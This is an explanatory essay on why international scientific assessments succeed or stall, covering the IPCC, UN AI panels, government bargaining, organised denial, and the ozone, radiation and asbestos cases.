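# Obstacles to international scientific consensus on AI and other technology risks, including organised denial

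## What is an international scientific consensus, and where can it fail?

A scientific consensus is broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the relevant experts that the evidence supports a claim. For dangers that cross borders, such as climate change, radiation or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments often ask experts from many countries to establish what is known, so that diplomats can negotiate over what to do without also disputing the facts. They usually do this through an assessment panel, a group of experts that reviews existing research for governments but does not make policy.

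The best-known international body for assessing scientific evidence is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. The IPCC says it does no research of its own and works from published literature.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel) to three-year terms in February 2026. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain.

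The International AI Safety Report is a separate assessment of the most capable AI systems and their risks. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts. The report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN AI Panel.

### Experts, documents and governments

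People use the word "consensus" for agreement among experts, for a document in which experts set out a joint judgement, and for agreement among governments. Curry (2024), in *Consensus, or Not?*, separates the first two. She calls a fairly stable body of shared understanding a "scientific consensus", and a collective judgement that an institution issues deliberately, often because a government asked for it, a "consensus of scientists". Curry, a critic of the IPCC, considers its findings a consensus of scientists. One can accept her distinction without accepting her view of the IPCC, since a document that experts write on request may still report an agreement that exists independently of it. Researchers can check whether such an agreement exists by surveying experts or counting papers.

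Scientific agreement, a joint report and government endorsement can each exist without the others. Astronomers agree that the Earth orbits the Sun, and they have not needed a panel to certify this or a government to endorse it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is a joint document, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. In 2023 the governments at Bletchley declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" before the assessment they wanted existed. Two years later, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) still found no scientific consensus on what AI is and what impact it can have.

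A whole field can share a mistake, so agreement among experts does not prove that they are right. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) discusses three conditions from the philosopher Boaz Miller under which agreement indicates knowledge. The experts must use common standards of evidence, different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion, and the people who agree must come from diverse social backgrounds, which makes it less likely that a common interest or prejudice explains their agreement. International panels find these conditions hard to meet because they draw on many disciplines with different ideas of what counts as evidence, and because choosing members by nationality can conflict with choosing them by expertise.

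Scholars also dispute whether panels should aim at consensus. Supporters argue that scientific reasoning ought to lead competent people from the same evidence to the same conclusion, so a failure to agree suggests bias or insufficient effort. De Pryck and Hulme point out that many of the IPCC's critics share this view of science, which implies that a single credible dissenter is enough to discredit the whole consensus. Opponents of consensus-seeking reply that the pressure to agree produces premature agreement and hides real disputes. They add that a panel would look fairer if it published its minority views, and that courts and parliaments have authority without unanimity. The IPCC's rules allow minority reports, but participants rarely use them. The objection that one dissenter discredits a consensus is much weaker if consensus means broad agreement, which does not require unanimity.

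### How an assessment works

An assessment begins with a mandate, which establishes who is requesting it and what it will cover. At the IPCC, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the member governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget. A mandate can exclude a subject before anyone has looked at the evidence. For example, the UN AI Panel is not allowed to assess military AI, however much research there is on it.

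The next step is choosing authors. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's own officers nominate experts, and the officers select from the lists, taking discipline, gender and region into account. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN AI Panel's open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

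The authors then read and weigh the existing literature. IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may also use government and industry reports whose quality they vouch for, and they use standard terms to say how confident they are in their findings. There is also a cut-off date for new papers. For the IPCC's sixth assessment, journals had to have accepted them roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft.

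The drafts then go to outside reviewers. Experts comment on the IPCC's first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing and publish their answers. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment. The International AI Safety Report has a lighter process. Subject specialists read early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers take up the comments "where appropriate".

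The authors also condense the findings, since few ministers will read a thousand pages. The IPCC does this in its Summary for Policymakers, whose wording scientists and governments settle together.

The panels differ most in the last step, approval. Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line and accept the long report behind it as a whole. The UN AI Panel's findings need no approval from the United Nations, and the International AI Safety Report's writers have full discretion over its content. Working without approval saves time and protects the science, but governments can more easily ignore a text they had no part in. In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) report that a participant in the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, a UN assessment without a formal mandate, said governments could ignore the assessment because they had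 neither asked for it nor influenced it.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the most widely used account of what such panels need. Information is credible to people if they think it meets scientific standards. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and took account of their interests and concerns. It is relevant ("salient" in the paper) if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time. All three are judgements that vary with the audience. State officials may trust a geological survey of an aquifer because other scientists reviewed it, while the landowners above the aquifer distrust it because the surveyors do not know the local conditions.

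Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment which falls below a threshold on any one of these qualities is likely to fail, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had eminent authors, but the governments in the biodiversity treaty had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it. Participants from developing countries challenged the legitimacy of the early IPCC, objecting that the process lacked scientists and perspectives from poorer countries.

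Steps that improve a panel's relevance, credibility or legitimacy can weaken one of the other two. If a panel lets officials help to frame the questions, its answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. If it keeps officials out, it may answer questions no ministry is asking. Excluding sceptics and experts outside the mainstream can protect credibility but reduce legitimacy, while including everyone can do the reverse. Some steps avoid this trade-off. Adding scientists from developing countries to a panel that rich countries dominate may bring in missing knowledge, raise more useful questions and give more governments a stake in the result.

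Sarkki and colleagues looked for these tensions in two workshops and eight interviews with people who had worked on biodiversity assessments. One tension was between speed and quality. A policy maker complained that he could not wait three years for peer-reviewed papers. Another was between clarity and completeness. A scientist on the third Global Biodiversity Outlook reported that its summary left out the uncertainty in the extinction scenarios, which the scientists considered one of their key findings. But a policy maker in the same study called it naïve to think that officials cannot handle ambiguity, and said that findings presented as absolute truths were harder to use. The sample shows that such tensions arise, but it is too small to show much about how often. The case studies by Cash and colleagues are also limited, because they cover water management, El Niño forecasts, crop research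 and fisheries rather than technology risks, and the researchers had found no formula for balancing the competing demands.

The UN AI Panel gains relevance by reporting quickly, but gives up some of the scrutiny that makes a finding hard to attack. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel with its predecessors. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which leaves room for extensive review, while the UN AI Panel must report every year on a technology that changes within months.

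### Five points of failure

An assessment can come to nothing at any of five points.

A scientific consensus can fail because the evidence does not exist or because the people who hold it do not share it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. Companies hold some of the existing evidence, and Velasco and colleagues note that outsiders may struggle to get access to it. Oweke adds that industry funds much AI research, which steers the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel mandated only to review existing research cannot fill these gaps itself.

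Experts may disagree even when they have the evidence. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts drew quite different conclusions from identical data. Some disputes inside the IPCC have been about how to model an uncertain process such as sea-level rise. Others, such as the one over the value of human lives, mixed facts with moral judgements that measurement could not have settled.

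The panel may be unable to agree on a text. Many international bodies work under a consensus rule, by which a text passes only if no participant formally objects. In this sense of the word, a government can be part of a consensus while privately disagreeing. The UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook had come with a negotiated summary for policymakers since 1997. Taipei Times (2025) reported that in October 2025 governments spent five days on the summary of the seventh edition and could not agree, with Saudi Arabia and the United States opposing references to phasing out fossil fuels. The scientists' full report still went ahead. IISD, which covers such negotiations, reported that delegates at the UN Environment Assembly that December could not agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions and left it out of the decision on the programme's strategy.

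A scientific consensus can fail if its audience does not believe the findings. Velasco and colleagues recall that genetically modified crops caused intense public controversy in the 1990s and 2000s, while studies converged on the view that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones. Governments can also reject findings, as the United States, Canada and Australia did with an international assessment of agricultural science that criticised industrial farming. Over 400 experts worked on it between 2005 and 2008. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection more to economic interests and entrenched policy than to any lack of rigour.

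Finally, governments may accept the findings and not act on them. Sarkki and colleagues give the example of fisheries. Scientists offered a range of options, and ministers often took the most optimistic one, or went beyond it, until many stocks were seriously depleted. The failed policy then reduced the credibility of the scientists who had advised on it.

### Organised denial and honest dissent

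Organised denial is a coordinated, funded effort to make the public or governments doubt well-supported findings about a harm. Honest dissenters disagree with a prevailing view, but some possible result would change their minds, and they do change them if that result arrives. An industry scientist can therefore be an honest dissenter, and a contrarian with no funding or organisation behind him is not part of organised denial even if he is plainly wrong. Because the definition of organised denial assumes well-supported findings, it is hard to apply in a field where experts have not yet agreed.

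Denial can operate at any of the five points. A company can withhold damaging data, or pay for research that makes a dispute among experts look larger than it is. A government can use the consensus rule to weaken or block a text, and participants told Sarkki and colleagues that veto rights let vested interests hamper progress in this way. Once a text is published, opponents can attack its credibility. Cash and colleagues observe that opponents typically do this by stressing uncertainty and disagreement. A government that has accepted a finding may still listen to people who urge it to wait for more research.

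However, none of the five failures proves denial. Evidence can be missing because the experiments are hard, and people can distrust a panel that has treated them badly. Saudi Arabia's and the United States' objections to wording on fossil fuels were part of a negotiation over policy language. Calling them organised denial would also require evidence of a coordinated and funded effort to cast doubt on the underlying findings.

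## How did the climate consensus form, and how do governments bargain over it?

Scientists took almost a century to agree that people were warming the planet, and governments joined the process only near the end. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth's surface by about 5 to 6°C. The gas absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off, so adding more of the gas keeps more heat near the surface. Arrhenius convinced few colleagues. Many thought the oceans would take up the extra carbon dioxide, or that the gas already in the air absorbed all the heat it could.

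These objections were reasonable, and answering them required new measurements. In the 1950s physicists showed that extra carbon dioxide continues to trap heat high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and dry. From 1958 the American chemist Charles Keeling measured the gas on a Hawaiian volcano and found more of it every year, so the oceans were not absorbing it all. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, working from early computer models, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

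International assessment of climate change grew out of meetings in Villach, Austria, that the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme held with an international council of scientific bodies. Scientists who met there in 1980 thought the risk serious but considered it too early to plan emissions controls. By October 1985, when scientists from 29 countries met there, researchers had found that methane and other minor greenhouse gases would together add about as much warming as carbon dioxide, so a given amount of warming would arrive decades sooner. The participants warned that the first half of the 21st century could bring a rise in temperature "greater than any in man's history" and urged scientists and policymakers to start working together on responses.

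The scientists at Villach spoke only for themselves. Several governments, including the United States, wanted an assessment they could take part in, and the same two UN agencies set up the IPCC to provide one. With each report, the IPCC expressed more confidence that people are warming the planet.

| Year | The IPCC's wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect "is not likely for a decade or more" | None given |
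| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
| 2001 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years is "likely" due to greenhouse gases | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is "very likely" due to greenhouse gases from human activity | Over 90% |
| 2013 | It is "extremely likely" that human influence has been the dominant cause of that warming | 95–100% |
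| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Stated as fact |

In 1990 the warming was still small enough to be natural variation. Over the next few years, researchers began comparing the pattern of warming with the patterns that different causes would produce. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter Sun would warm both, and the measurements matched the greenhouse pattern. Industry groups attacked the 1995 sentence, but longer records and better models later strengthened it. The agreement came to rest on several lines of evidence, one of Boaz Miller's conditions for treating agreement as a sign of knowledge.

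### Confidence and likelihood

Words such as "likely" have fixed meanings in IPCC reports. Authors can state their confidence in a finding at five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Where they can estimate a probability, they use likelihood terms instead. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. A "likely" finding may therefore have a one in three chance of being wrong. The 2021 sentence on human influence has no such term, because the IPCC lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

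These terms show how sure the authors are of a statement, but authors can often raise their confidence by claiming less. They can be more confident that the sea will rise than that it will rise by half a metre, for example, but the first statement is less informative.

### Line-by-line approval

Government delegations approve the Summary for Policymakers in a plenary session with the authors present, and any delegation may propose different wording. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters behind the summary. When a dispute holds up the session, the delegations concerned and some of the authors meet in a smaller group, called a huddle, to find wording that everyone can accept. Governments find it easier to remove or blur a finding than to insert a false one, because the IPCC works by consensus and a persistent objector can hold out for a deletion, while the authors can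 refuse a false insertion.

Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* describes how governments bargained over the IPCC's synthesis report in March 2023, when the approval meeting ran two days over. Saudi Arabia resisted Finland's suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Norway weakened wording on emission cuts. China tried to delete the finding that carbon emissions must fall by two-thirds within 12 years to hold warming to 1.5°C, but it was willing to leave the figures in an accompanying chart, so it evidently objected to the finding's prominence.

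The draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions referred to "the phase-out of fossil fuels". According to Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (2025), China proposed replacing this with a "phase down of unabated coal power", meaning coal plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide, and a phase-out of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the original phrase. The published summary uses "phase-out" only once, about facilities with high emissions.

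In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates presided over COP28, the annual UN climate summit, where many countries wanted to commit to phasing out fossil fuels. The presidency claimed there was "no science" behind a phase-out as a way to keep warming below 1.5°C, and a spokesperson later defended this as "quoting the science".

The claim was misleading, because the same summary still contained the relevant numbers. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world typically uses about 95% less coal, 60% less oil and 45% less gas in 2050 than in 2019. Oil and gas use does not reach zero by then, so the term "phase-out" is debatable, but the scenarios clearly require deep cuts. The deletion removed a phrase that negotiators could have quoted, but the summit still ended with a call for the world to move away from fossil fuels.

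Governments argue over single words because negotiators treat the approved summary as settled. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) describes the IPCC's task as producing a "politically legitimized consensus" and notes that governments do not usually question the approved view in the UN climate talks. Hai says that journalists and treaty negotiators typically cite the summary rather than the long report behind it.

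### What divides governments

Hai tested two ideas about how governments bargain over climate findings. The first is that countries with high emissions want weaker findings, while those most exposed to climate change want stronger ones. The second is that large emitters quarrel with one another over who should bear the cost. Countries that industrialised early, such as the United States and Britain, point to the fast-growing emissions of China and India, which in turn point to what the rich countries have emitted since they industrialised.

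Hai took the evidence from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an IISD publication that reports on the approval sessions. The study covers 574 statements in the summaries of the three main volumes of the IPCC's fifth assessment and the three of its sixth. Hai recorded a country as opposing the draft if it proposed a change to a statement, and as supporting the draft if it spoke against the change. On one statement about cutting emissions, for example, India and Saudi Arabia proposed a change and New Zealand, the UK, Canada and Ireland resisted it.

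Hai used these records to estimate each country's position on a single line, with countries that usually took the same side close together. Hai treated silence as a position between the two sides. The United States and other early industrialisers were towards one end, and India and other emerging economies were towards the other.

Hai then compared these positions with each country's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2013 and its general alignment at the UN. Political scientists estimate this alignment from votes in the General Assembly and use it as a measure of support for the US-led international order. Alignment explained 48% of the variation in positions that emissions left unexplained, and emissions explained 13% of the variation that alignment left unexplained. Together, the two measures explained about half of the total variation. A country's UN voting record therefore predicts its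 side in the plenary much better than its emissions do, but this correlation does not establish that alignment causes the position.

Hai's explanation is that certainty has changed what governments fight about. While a finding is uncertain, large emitters that disagree about who should pay can still agree to stress the doubt, because doubt weakens the case for expensive cuts. Once the finding is firm, they no longer share that strategy and argue over blame and cost instead. If so, disputes should follow governments' UN alignment more closely when a statement is certain than when it is uncertain.

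To test this, Hai compared the 3,655 pairs formed by the 86 countries that took part at least twice. For each statement, a pair scored 100 if the two countries took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not interact. Hai also rated each statement's uncertainty from 1 to 4, using the IPCC's own terms. Pairs with different UN alignments disagreed more than other pairs, and the difference was smaller for uncertain statements, as the explanation predicts. Hai had expected uncertainty to increase conflict between large and small emitters, but found no detectable effect.

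The effect is also small. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 of the 574 statements and disagreed on 22. For countries furthest apart in UN alignment, the expected score is 0.37 points higher on the most uncertain statements than on the most certain ones, with a wide margin of error. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, that would mean about two fewer disagreements across all six reports.

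Gaps in the data limit these results. Many small countries send few delegates and so rarely speak in the plenary. The model places these countries in the middle, so the study may understate the conflict between polluters and vulnerable countries. According to Quartz, the Bulletin's reporters are also excluded from the huddles, where much of the detailed bargaining takes place. The coding records who wanted to change a draft, but not whether the change would have made it stronger or weaker. Both assessments also date from after the IPCC had become confident that people were warming the planet. A comparison with the early 1990s, when this was still in doubt, would better test whether certainty changed the conflict.

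Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that governments will stop arguing once the science is clear, and reason not to take easy agreement as a success. Hai suggests that uncertainty may have helped almost every country to join the 2015 Paris Agreement, whose commitments are voluntary and carry no formal penalties.

### Do the reports err towards caution?

Government bargaining is one reason to suspect that IPCC reports understate the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed another in *Climate Change Prediction*, arguing that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and distrusts alarming claims. Such a bias would affect a draft before any government saw it, and would arise even without outside attacks, unlike seepage, in which scientists hedge in response to attacks.

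Sea-level projections illustrate their case. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century, but this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models could not yet represent. The report disclosed this omission, but a reader who saw only the numbers could take 59 cm for an upper limit. In 2013 the IPCC included some of the missing ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 cm. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than most models had projected.

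*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's 1990 projection of about 0.3°C per decade, which assumed that emissions would continue unchecked, was too high. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also overstated the threat to Himalayan glaciers, claiming without a sound basis that they could disappear by 2035. The IPCC retracted the claim in 2010.

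The IPCC has understated some changes that its models represented poorly or left out, notably in ice, while projections of average temperature have mostly been about right. This record does not fit well with a general bias towards caution. A fair test of that hypothesis would compare all the IPCC's projections with what happened, not just a few well-known examples for or against it.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

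Governments at the IPCC are currently disputing when the next reports should appear. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed to publish its concluding synthesis report in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three main volumes. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff (2026), governments had settled the timetable of every earlier assessment within two years of its start. By December 2026, almost three and a half years into the seventh, they still had not settled its timetable.

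The dates matter because of the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends in November 2028. The scientists in charge of the volumes have proposed that governments approve all three by September 2028. Opponents want to move the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to 2029. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus favoured the later date at the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the volumes in 2028.

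The main argument for allowing more time is fairness. Researchers in poorer countries find it harder to publish, so an early cut-off date excludes more of their work. A small ministry may also struggle to review several long drafts at once. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said in Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that tying the reports to UN negotiations endangered the IPCC's independence.

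Supporters of the 2028 schedule dispute that it is rushed. Carbon Brief reports that Luxembourg argued the new schedule is no tighter than that of the fifth assessment, which it considers the proper comparison because the pandemic delayed the sixth. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh assessment also includes fewer special reports. Under its own rules, the IPCC should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. The appeal to fairness is also weaker because the least developed countries, which have some of the fewest resources for research and review, oppose the delay. The chair of their negotiating group, Adao Soares Barbosa, called it "a betrayal to vulnerable developing countries".

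Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also considered some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate. One way to distinguish obstruction from legitimate concern is to see how governments respond to remedies that require less delay or none. In October 2025 the scientists offered a schedule with longer review periods, but governments failed to agree on that too. UA.News (2026), relaying Climate Home News, reported that delegates in Addis Ababa discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which could have raised the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter. The proposal lapsed when the session ended without a budget or a timetable.

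The countries that want more time do not all take the same position either. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reports that at the November 2026 climate summit Kenya, with China's support, asked for time and resources so that scientists from developing countries could take part. Russia, India and Saudi Arabia simply opposed having the reports ready for the stocktake.

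Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and agreed on a budget for 2027 early on 4 December. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* puts the budget at about 10 million Swiss francs. A French diplomatic source quoted there said the opponents of the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave way when countries from five continents united against them and China joined the majority.

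The IPCC's budget removed the danger that work would stop in 2027. But governments postponed the decision on the report timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). UA.News reports that they also deferred funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on.

The consensus rule favours the countries that want to wait, because they can make 2028 impossible by objecting for long enough, even if they never win agreement for 2029. IPCC chair Jim Skea told Carbon Brief that the rival schedules begin to diverge during 2027, when scientists must set dates for reviews and authors' meetings. If the volumes miss the stocktake, negotiators will have to rely on the 2021–22 assessment and shorter reports from other bodies.

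The line-up only partly matches the split that Hai found. India, Saudi Arabia and Russia oppose the Europeans, as their UN votes would suggest, but many poor and small countries have sided with Europe. Such countries may look neutral in Hai's data because they seldom speak during approval. The dispute also differs from an argument over the findings, because the governments that want more time have publicly argued for it on grounds of fairness, rigour and independence. Delay can still benefit a government that expects to dislike what the report says.

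### The US withdrawal

The United States has left the bargaining altogether. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists both the IPCC and the UN climate convention, the treaty on which the Paris Agreement is based. It contains no objection to any scientific finding. The reason given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) is that the organisations operate contrary to US "national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty".

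American officials had already stayed away from an IPCC session in China in early 2025, Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported. When the United States formally withdrew, the IPCC also lost what Reuters describes as its biggest funder. Its finances were already weak. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told governments in March 2026 that the IPCC had been spending more than it received for the past few years.

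The withdrawal has also changed the balance among the governments that remain. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries resisting the 2028 schedule were gaining influence as climate diplomacy "faces a leadership vacuum". Having left the IPCC, the world's second-largest emitter can no longer block a sentence in a summary, but other countries also cannot hold it to a text that it did not help write or approve.

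## Why did consensus succeed on some other risks and stall on others?

Climate change is unusually hard for a panel to assess, because almost every economy burns fossil fuels and much of the damage comes decades after the emissions. Governments have also consulted scientists about the ozone layer, radiation, asbestos, genetically modified crops and chemical pollution, and have twice failed to commission an assessment of solar geoengineering. These six cases differ in how directly anyone could measure the harm, who stood to lose, whether substitutes existed and how the responsible body made its decisions.

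### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability also lets CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

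At first, ozone loss from CFCs was only a prediction. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, argued that governments should wait for evidence, although it promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The ban cost little because other propellants were cheap, but refrigeration had no such easy replacement. As chemists revised their measurements of the reactions, the US National Academy of Sciences changed its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, and then to only 2 to 4% in 1984. By then, an honest dissenter had good reasons to doubt that the problem was urgent.

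In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in about ten years. No model had predicted this. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others proposed a change in the winds or nitrogen compounds that form when the Sun is active. In August and September 1987 research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found the least ozone where a chlorine compound was most abundant, which strongly implicated CFCs. The team announced this at the end of September, two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

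Governments acted before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, but they had other evidence. In a 1986 international assessment, about 150 scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would deplete ozone around the world. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators relied on these global projections and never discussed Antarctica. The hole probably still influenced them, since by then it was front-page news.

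Around 1980, when regulation looked less likely, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes for CFCs. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it came out in favour of international limits. In March 1988 a large scientific review reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The evidence had met the condition the company set in 1975. DuPont also had commercial reasons to stop, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and a worldwide ban would create a market for the replacements.

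The treaty also makes it hard for a few countries to hold up the rest. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided that majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. In 1990 they set up a fund to pay for developing countries to switch away from these chemicals. Every UN member state has joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

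### Radiation

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died six months later. The governments that tested weapons described the danger as negligible, while critics expected cancers and genetic damage. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to assess the evidence. Its members are states, which send scientists to represent them. It started with 15 members and now has 31.

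Velasco and colleagues describe UNSCEAR as a template for later panels. It evaluates the sources and effects of radiation and leaves safety standards, enforcement and economic questions to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The committee had to defend this boundary in its first report, in 1958, when the Soviet Union wanted the report to call for an end to weapons tests and most other members refused. Opponents of testing could still use the report, because the committee concluded that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic harm. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere. They gave up less than they might have, since they could continue testing underground.

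Scientists could measure the fallout in soil, milk and children's teeth, but not the harm from a small dose, because the few extra cancers it might cause cannot be distinguished from the many that occur anyway. UNSCEAR has kept its authority even though experts still disagree about that harm after seventy years. Most regulators deal with this uncertainty by assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose.

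Velasco and colleagues attribute this authority to secure funding from the UN's regular budget and to the separation of assessment from regulation, which they think protects experts from political pressure. The separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the IPCC also leaves policy to governments yet faces far more political pressure. The separation also means that UNSCEAR cannot weigh a technology's benefits against its risks and depends on other bodies to act on its findings. Most countries have no seat on UNSCEAR, and scientists from rich countries dominated its early work.

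### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, usually decades after people inhale it. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the main type still sold, mostly in cement roofing and pipes. The World Health Organization classes it as a carcinogen, dozens of countries have banned it, and builders can use other fibres and materials instead.

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with 167 parties, governs trade in hazardous chemicals. When countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical, the treaty's scientific committee checks their reports against fixed criteria and can recommend that the parties list it. Listing gives importing countries information about the chemical and the right to refuse shipments, but does not ban it. The parties can list a chemical only by consensus, so a single government can block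 a listing.

The committee recommended listing chrysotile, and the parties have agreed since 2006 that it meets the criteria, but they have never listed it. Canada, Russia, India and four other countries objected in 2006. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Canada was still among the objectors five years later, along with Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam. After the 2019 conference, a pro-asbestos alliance of trade unions thanked ten countries for keeping chrysotile off the list (*Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos*, 2019).

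The parties last debated chrysotile on 7 May 2025. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, record that 33 countries and the European Union supported listing it. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Belarus and India cited its importance to their economies, and Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. The parties postponed the matter to their next conference, scheduled for April 2027 in Panama City (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

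Researchers have found the diseases in chrysotile miners and factory workers for decades, so the claim that there is no evidence is false. The industry's more careful argument is that dense cement locks the fibres in and trained workers can handle it safely. But builders release the fibres when they cut or demolish the cement, and many have neither training nor masks. Canada's record suggests that economic interest matters more here than the evidence does. It closed its last asbestos mines in 2011 and dropped its objection the following year, although the science had not changed.

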